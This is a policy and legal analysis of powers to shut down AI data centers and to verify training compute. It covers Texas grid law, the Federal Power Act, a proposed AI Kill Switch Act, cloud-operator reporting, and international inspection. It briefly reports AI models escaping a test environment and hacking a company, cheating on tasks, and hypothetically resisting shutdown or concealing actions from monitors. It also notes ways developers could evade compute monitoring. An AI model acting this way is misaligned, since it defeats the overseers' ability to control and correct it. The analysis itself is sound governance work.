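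Texas has gone further than most states in regulating very large users of electricity. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that want at least 75 megawatts, and regulators may lower that threshold. A new customer must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that it controls the site, and disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in Texas. It must also give details of any backup generators that could meet at least half its demand.

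For large customers that connect after December 31, 2025, the utility must also install, before connecting them, any equipment it needs to curtail their use during "firm load shed", when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders involuntary cuts because supply can't meet demand. In a less severe grid emergency, ERCOT can, after reasonable notice, have these customers reduce their use or switch to backup generators.

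The law allows the equipment to be used only during an electricity shortage, and ERCOT would restore the power once the shortage ended. Some news reports called the equipment a kill switch, and it could be very useful for stopping a data center. But when there is plenty of electricity, ERCOT would have no authority to disconnect a campus, however dangerous the models running there might be. The first buildings at Abilene opened in 2025, so the requirement may not cover them.

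The Texas legislature could fix part of this by adding another trigger, such as a named official's finding that a site is running an AI system that threatens lives. The utility could use the same equipment, and the amendment could protect the utility from lawsuits. ERCOT would be a poor choice to make that finding because its engineers know about power flows, not AI.

The governor may already have a broader power. The Texas Disaster Act lets the governor commandeer private property when necessary to cope with a disaster, which the act defines to include cybersecurity events. A governor could try to take over a data center and have it switched off. This might be an exception to the finding by Colgan and colleagues, but nobody has tested using the power this way. The owners would want compensation, and could argue that a power to use property in an emergency does not cover closing a business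 to prevent an emergency.

### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the energy secretary act without notice or a hearing during a war, a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, or an emergency from "other causes". That last phrase is broad enough that a secretary might apply it to an AI system attacking power plants.

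The orders the section authorizes are less suitable. The secretary can require temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity, but the section doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. The secretary could try to get around this by ordering a utility to deliver a data center's electricity to others, but a court might see that as a disguised shutdown unless they needed the power.

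In practice, the Energy Department has used section 202(c) to keep electricity flowing. It has repeatedly ordered a coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its planned closing date. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, it authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, and issued similar orders for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas. These orders were meant to free electricity for homes by moving data centers from grid power to their own generators, which keep the computers running.

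A newer section would better fit an emergency in which an AI agent was attacking the grid from a data center. Since 2015, the energy secretary has been able to order emergency measures to protect critical electric infrastructure if the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack. The orders can apply to the infrastructure's users as well as its owners, so the secretary could plausibly order the data center to disconnect. The government would have to show that the attack was "malicious", a term that may not fit software whose owner meant no harm. The power would also not help if the agent were attacking hospitals or banks.

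### Sites with their own power

Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might leave the machines running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. In one of them, in July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their own supplies at nearly the same time, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid engineers worried about the effect on other customers, since a sudden drop in demand can destabilize the system.

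Backup generators commonly have enough fuel on site to run for a day or more. Some halls built for training have less backup than ordinary data centers, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage. A power cut might therefore stop a training run immediately while models in another hall kept answering users.

Sites with permanent generators are harder to stop through electricity law, because a utility can't disconnect turbines that it doesn't own and that send no power through its lines. Officials would need an order against the turbine operator or the gas pipeline company. Environmental law applies to the turbines, as it has to xAI's, but it works through permits and lawsuits that take months.

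An order to cut a data center's power would be effective only if it named the site's operator and covered every source of electricity, including batteries and generators. An official who could issue that order could instead tell the operator to switch off only the machines running the model, which would spare the building's other customers and be easier to reverse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would create a power to order developers to stop their systems. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu's office announced it on July 23 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and it will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

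The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

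Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
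- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a company to respond in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights and technical records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance through an audit, technical data, an inspection or other forensic methods. The bill does not set a deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

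A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. By contrast, the Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic in June offered no appeal.

Companies that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A month of disobedience could therefore cost up to $600 million, about a fifth of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX each month at full capacity. A large developer could afford that for a while, and the department would have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine. But the department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction. Enforcement would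 then ultimately depend, as in any other lawsuit, on a judge's power to hold the company in contempt.

### When the secretary could act

The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before giving an order, so the bill does not allow an order based only on a risk. The bill also directs the department to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, when there is evidence of a credible risk. But those measures would be part of the companies' own shutdown capabilities, which are separate from the emergency power to give orders.

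The fourth kind of incident makes the trigger quite loose in practice. An AI agent that cheats on a programming task is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and developers see this regularly. The proportionality requirement would make it hard to justify a full shutdown over something so minor, but the secretary would still have a lot of discretion. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill specifies fairly well who decides, but it does a poor job of defining when a shutdown is justified.

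The bill might not cover the events that Lieu's office cites as reasons for it. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. The department would have a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's systems were not a controlled environment.

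The other is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the public record does not show that the model had killed anyone, caused $100 million in damage or resisted a shutdown. The secretary would have had to argue that a model that helps a user with forbidden work is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

### What the bill leaves out

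The bill targets companies that serve models to others, but several parties that control frontier compute do not fit that description.

| Party or model | Covered? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's public models | Yes, if they meet the cost and revenue thresholds |
| Microsoft, when it sells access to OpenAI's models | Probably, on the same terms |
| An unreleased model at a company that already sells others | Unclear |
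| A laboratory with no products | No |
| A training run | Probably not |
| Oracle and Crusoe, as suppliers of OpenAI's machines and buildings | Probably not |
| The mid-sized firm imagined by Colgan and colleagues | No, unless it earned $500 million from the model |

Unreleased models are the most important gap. A developer might use its best model internally for months before selling it, and during that time the model has no outside users or revenue from them. The department could argue that a company covered because of one model has duties for all its expensive models, since the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The company could reply that the definition ties outside users and revenue to the same technology. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any model above the cost threshold, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

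Training raises a similar problem, because the listed actions cover output, access and shutting down a system, but do not explicitly include stopping a training run. A court might read "shut down" broadly, but it would have to decide whether a partly trained model is already an AI system "developed" with the required amount of compute.

An order to OpenAI would not bind its landlords or suppliers. If OpenAI refused, the bill would not give the secretary power to order Oracle to switch off the chips in Abilene. The secretary would need a court order that named Oracle. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. The bill partly avoids this criticism because it requires companies to build and maintain the means of stopping their models. But it does not cover the case Colgan and colleagues describe, in which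 the developer does not control the copy causing harm.

### Could someone misuse the switch?

Critics of kill switches object that the switch is itself a security risk. Hackers or a hostile government could try to use it to disable a model that hospitals, banks or the military depend on. A president could also threaten to use the switch against a company for political reasons.

The usual reply is that developers already have these controls. OpenAI built its halt system without being legally required to, and Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June. Under the bill, an official would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. The government would have no switch of its own, so someone who broke into the department's computers could not turn off a model directly. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to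 require companies to plan for moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier model.

This reply is persuasive about remote attacks but less so about forged orders. A company facing fines of $20 million a day would feel pressure to act on a convincing message before checking it. The bill does not specify how a company should confirm that an order is real, or require it to protect its shutdown controls against intruders. The department could cover both in the voluntary standards it must publish within 180 days of the bill becoming law, but mandatory rules would be safer. For example, a company could have to call back a known official and get two of its own senior employees to approve a full shutdown. These checks need not take more than a few minutes.

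## Verifying a training run: who has a right to the evidence

Before officials can enforce a limit on training, they need to know how much compute a run used, who ran it and what it was for. The developer knows all of this. A cloud operator can usually work out how much compute a customer used and who the customer is, but it knows much less about the purpose. Officials can see either company's records only if someone volunteers them or the law gives officials a right to them.

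### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. If 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP:

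100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

The Abilene campus has about ten times as many H100-equivalents. If OpenAI used all of it for one run at the same utilization, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three days. A regulator that received quarterly reports might not learn of the run until months after it ended.

Specialists can disagree about such estimates. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 FLOP would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the peak speed used in this report, about 38,000 would be enough.

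The number format matters too, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s falls just short of that threshold in 16-bit operations but reaches about 2 × 10^20 in 8-bit operations, so its owner could have disputed whether it had to report the cluster.

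A developer can also estimate compute from the model. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, a small piece of text from which the model learns. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and learned from about 60 tokens per parameter. The initial training would then have taken about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Only Anthropic can confirm those inputs, whereas an operator can count chips and hours without knowing the model's details.

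### What an operator's records can establish

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial cloud companies and reviewed the privacy policies of others. They found that operators already collect much of the data needed for verification, because they use it to bill customers and maintain their machines.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Which account had how many chips, and for how long | Whether the chips were busy, and with one job or several |
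| Power use | Whether the chips were working | The number of operations, because power does not rise in proportion to them |
| Network traffic | Which machines worked together, and how much data they exchanged with the outside | Which model they were training or running |
| Counters on the chips | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Whether all of them belonged to one run |
| The customer's code and data | The model, the training data and the purpose | Little, but operators normally can't look |

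Bills give an upper limit on the size of a run. If a customer rented too few chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in the time it had them, the operator can rule out a run that large on its machines. Bills are also very hard for customers to falsify. A customer could disguise a run's power and network patterns, but this would probably slow the run down.

If a customer rented enough chips, the operator has to work out what the customer used them for. A typical large training run in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, the software was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of AI model a job used. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Even at 95%, an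 operator that checked 200 large jobs a month would get about ten wrong, and each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Training has also become harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after initial training, copies of the model produce huge numbers of answers and the developer's software grades them. To an operator, this can look a lot like serving the model to users.

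A developer could also split a run among several operators so that none of them sees the whole run. Banks face the same problem with customers who split large cash deposits to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators track both a customer's total compute use and how fast it uses compute, because a customer with enough chips for a very large run stands out even if it leaves before its total use is large.

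Outsiders can learn some things about a data center without anyone's permission. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the Abilene campus from satellite images of its cooling equipment, building permits, company statements and drone footage. In March 2026, two of the buildings looked finished but had fewer parked cars than the working ones. A month later Oracle said only 200 megawatts were in operation, so Epoch dated the opening of those two buildings to May. This kind of evidence can show how much a site could compute, but not who used it on a given day or for what.

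### The cloud operator as regulator

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use cloud operators as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. Operators would protect developers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer used, check customers' statements against those records, and refuse service to customers who broke the rules. Few companies have enough chips for frontier training, so a government would need to supervise only a few operators. For example, if a customer said it was training several small models but the machines behaved as if they were training one large one, the operator would investigate.

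This works best where developers rent from independent companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, so Google could not avoid them by saying it has no customer. But Google's data center staff would then report on Google DeepMind, and both answer to the same management. The government would have to audit Google's records itself and would lose much of the benefit of an intermediary.

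Operators can tell how much compute a customer used and usually who the customer is. They generally can't tell whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or trained it on biological data. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one such fact without revealing everything else about the run. The chip runs the customer's code in a protected area and signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in a working data center.

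CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI has no exception for voluntary safety warnings, and contracts like it are another obstacle. A voluntary reporting scheme would therefore fail with some of the most important customers, while a legal duty to report would override the contract.

Congress could require cloud providers to report customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash transactions to the government. A compute reporting requirement would be similar, and probably less intrusive, because it would apply to a few companies instead of millions of individuals.

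There is therefore a strong case for requiring operators to keep and report records, but a much weaker one for requiring them to judge the purpose of a training run, because they would have to rely on uncertain evidence and accuse their own largest customers.

### Models that are already trained

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that compute rules concentrate on training while developers increasingly get better results by using more compute when a model runs. A model can try a problem many times, reason for longer or work with other copies of itself. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute. A model that stayed below a training threshold could therefore become more capable later without further training.

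Ansari thinks the argument for using cloud operators carries over to running models, because the same companies provide the machines. The practical work would be very different, because a training customer signs one large contract, while a popular model receives a huge number of short requests, many of them from other software. Checking each request would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

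Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the model itself and wanted to evade the rules.

Open weights make the problem worse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on rented machines, or on their own computer if the model is small enough. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no cloud operator can recall the copies.

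Operators would still be useful for detecting the largest deployments. Running a million copies of a model takes a lot of chips wherever the weights came from, and the operator would see from its billing records that somebody was using them. A single copy that helps one person build a weapon would probably escape notice.

### Know-your-customer rules

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential uses in hacking. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticized such identity checks as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American companies' competitiveness.

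In January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021.

BIS has since used chip controls to push cloud companies to check their customers. On November 19, 2026, it closed part of the gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad without a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days to keep serving them. BIS (2026)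 announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The limit for each data center, or group of linked data centers, is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would perform slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in a year. A site below the limit therefore could not give its Chinese customers enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run within a decade, though a customer could combine machines from unrelated sites.

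To comply with the rule, an operator must find out where each large customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it. The rule gives operators no similar reason to investigate American developers, and it does not require any customer to disclose what it is training.

BIS also briefly addressed the purpose of training. It issued guidance with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 for cloud companies that trained advanced models in the United States for local subsidiaries of foreign companies (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The cloud companies were to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, so cloud companies now have little reason to ask.

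### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA is probably the best existing federal power for collecting evidence about training. It lets the government demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their property and take sworn testimony. BIS has long used it to survey industries that supply the military.

Biden's October 2023 order used the DPA to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. It also made owners of very large clusters report the clusters' location and capacity. In September 2024, BIS proposed to collect this information every quarter and to include runs that a company planned to start within six months. Without advance notice, a run that lasts only a few days could end before BIS learned of it. Trump revoked the order before BIS finished the rule.

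The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could send out new surveys without new legislation. But the section will lapse with most of the act on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

Section 705 applies to any person, so the Commerce Department could send the same questions to Oracle and OpenAI and compare the answers. If OpenAI reported a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and Oracle's records showed enough chip use for 3 × 10^26 FLOP, officials could ask about the difference. No state AI law provides for such a comparison.

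The section lets the government collect only what it needs to administer or enforce the DPA, and a company could argue that a survey about the safety of commercial AI has little to do with national defense. Officials must also define an inquiry's purpose in advance and confirm that no other agency already has reliable data. They must generally keep confidential answers secret, which protects developers but prevents outside researchers from checking the results. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same penalties as one that disobeys a priority order.

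### State laws bind developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

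New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

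These laws put their duties on developers. CoreWeave does not have to confirm that a customer counted its compute correctly, and California's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees, not a data center technician who notices a problem. If a developer wrongly decided that its model was below 10^26 FLOP, the state might never find out. The Illinois audits could change this if auditors compare the developer's figures with its cloud bills.

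The EU's AI Act comes closer to verifying how much compute a training run used. Developers of general-purpose models must record that figure and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from either the hardware or the model, as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. The Commission can also demand access to the model to evaluate it, but the developer still produces most of the evidence.

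Developers can offer more evidence than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute. The company also plans to bring in independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. The evaluators could then ask what a training run was for, which cloud records don't show. But a developer can withdraw this access unless a contract or law gives the evaluators a right to it.

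### Subpoenas and stored data

An agency with a specific suspicion can use a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships, including the cloud contracts. It could ask about training runs too, but only for purposes within its authority, which mostly concern competition and consumer protection.

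Demands to a cloud company also have to comply with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects data that customers store or process with a service open to the public. The required procedure depends on what officials want:

- With a subpoena, they can get the customer's name and address, the type and length of service, session times, and how the customer paid.
- For more detailed records of use, they generally need a court order based on specific facts that connect the records to a criminal investigation.
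- For the customer's code, data and model weights, they need a warrant in practice.

Prosecutors may therefore need only a subpoena to find out who rented a cluster, but they need a warrant to find out what the customer trained. To get either the order or the warrant, they would need evidence of some offense other than training a large model. They can ask a provider to preserve its records for 90 days while they seek either one, and they can renew the request once.

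If the act covers CoreWeave's service, it also generally bars CoreWeave from giving a customer's usage records to the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, without legal process or the customer's consent. CoreWeave could give the same records to a private safety institute without violating the act, which restricts the disclosure of non-content records only when the recipient is a government agency. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would still forbid that disclosure.

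An exception for emergencies lets a provider disclose data to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and the disclosure can't wait. This might cover an AI agent attacking hospitals, but it is unlikely to cover a training run that might lead to a dangerous model next year.

The simplest solution is for the developer to consent, in its cloud contract, to the operator sending certain usage records to a named agency. The government could make that consent a condition of a permit, a loan or an export license.

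### Inspecting a data center

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. A judge can approve an inspection without any suspicion of a violation if it follows a neutral plan, such as visiting every site above a certain size once a year.

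A statute can allow warrantless inspections of a few "closely regulated" industries if it limits the time, place and scope of the inspections. In 2015, the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and held that a hotel must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker when the police demand its guest records.

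Frontier data centers probably don't qualify today because they have no comparable history of regulation. Congress could still create an effective inspection system by letting inspectors get administrative warrants quickly and requiring operators to preserve their logs in the meantime. The short delay would matter little for a check of last month's records, unless the operator used it to delete them.

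A developer has weaker protection for its operator's own records. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), bank customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of their accounts. The Court limited this principle in 2018 for mobile phone location records, mainly because they reveal so much about a person's private life. A record of how many chips a company rented is much more like a bank record. The operator could still object that a demand was too broad or irrelevant, and the developer could rely on the Stored Communications Act.

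### Is 10^26 FLOP the right threshold?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

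Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models were probably trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, but some of its powerful models are not "frontier models", so the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them.

The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million of compute has a similar weakness. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that sum buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. A developer whose training run needs only half as much compute could stay below the threshold unless spending on experiments and earlier models also counts.

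McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The proposal is more credible because it would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

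A lower threshold is easier to write into law than to verify. The table assumes 16-bit operations and 40% utilization.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Time to reach it with all of Abilene | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | A 2025 proposal for a treaty | 41 minutes | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Anthropic's recommendation | 7 hours | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, Biden's revoked order | 3 days | 8,000 |

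A regulator can track everyone with 8,000 H100s fairly easily, but far more companies and universities have 800. Lowering the threshold also helps only temporarily. If developers became three times as efficient every year, they would offset a tenfold reduction after about two years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring models by perplexity, which is how well they predict text after the initial training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks this is much better than measuring compute alone, because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Perplexity would also be harder than compute to verify from outside. An operator can count chips, but measuring perplexity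 requires running the model on agreed test texts, which only the developer can allow.

Another option is to limit a company's total research compute instead of the size of each run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent progress, which would favor such limits. A developer could not evade them by splitting one large run into many small ones. Bills would also be more useful as evidence than they are for single runs, because they already total everything a customer used. It would still be hard to separate research from serving users, and a developer would have a strong incentive to label its research as service.

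### Evidence for an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would need evidence from the other's territory that it could trust. American officials could learn what American companies were doing from a survey under section 705, but China would have little reason to believe a summary of confidential answers. It would have similar reason to doubt records from American operators abroad, which Richardson and colleagues suggest using to check developers' commitments. The state laws don't provide foreign governments with evidence either.

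The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a better legal model. It lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to allow these inspections in the United States. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another country can request when it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An AI treaty would need a similar law that gives inspectors access to operators' logs as well as buildings.

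*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A state that defeated one method might fail to defeat the others. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attack. Whistleblower programs could start much sooner, but informants would need legal protection in both countries.

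*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster could break the ban only very slowly. But the monitoring would cover many ordinary companies and laboratories, and American inspectors would need a legal basis to enter each of them.

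Anthropic's disclosure makes such agreements harder to design. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would let developers publish improvements in training methods because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters become a threat sooner. Another commenter in the thread concludes that hidden projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

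Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He estimates that a model as strong as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. A secret project could do that in a year with 8,000 H100-equivalents, which would need only about 6.5 megawatts at Abilene's efficiency. In a satellite image, a building that size looks like any other small data center. Finding it would probably take chip sales records, intelligence or an informant. If it were in the United States and its owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need enough evidence for a criminal warrant before anyone could go in.
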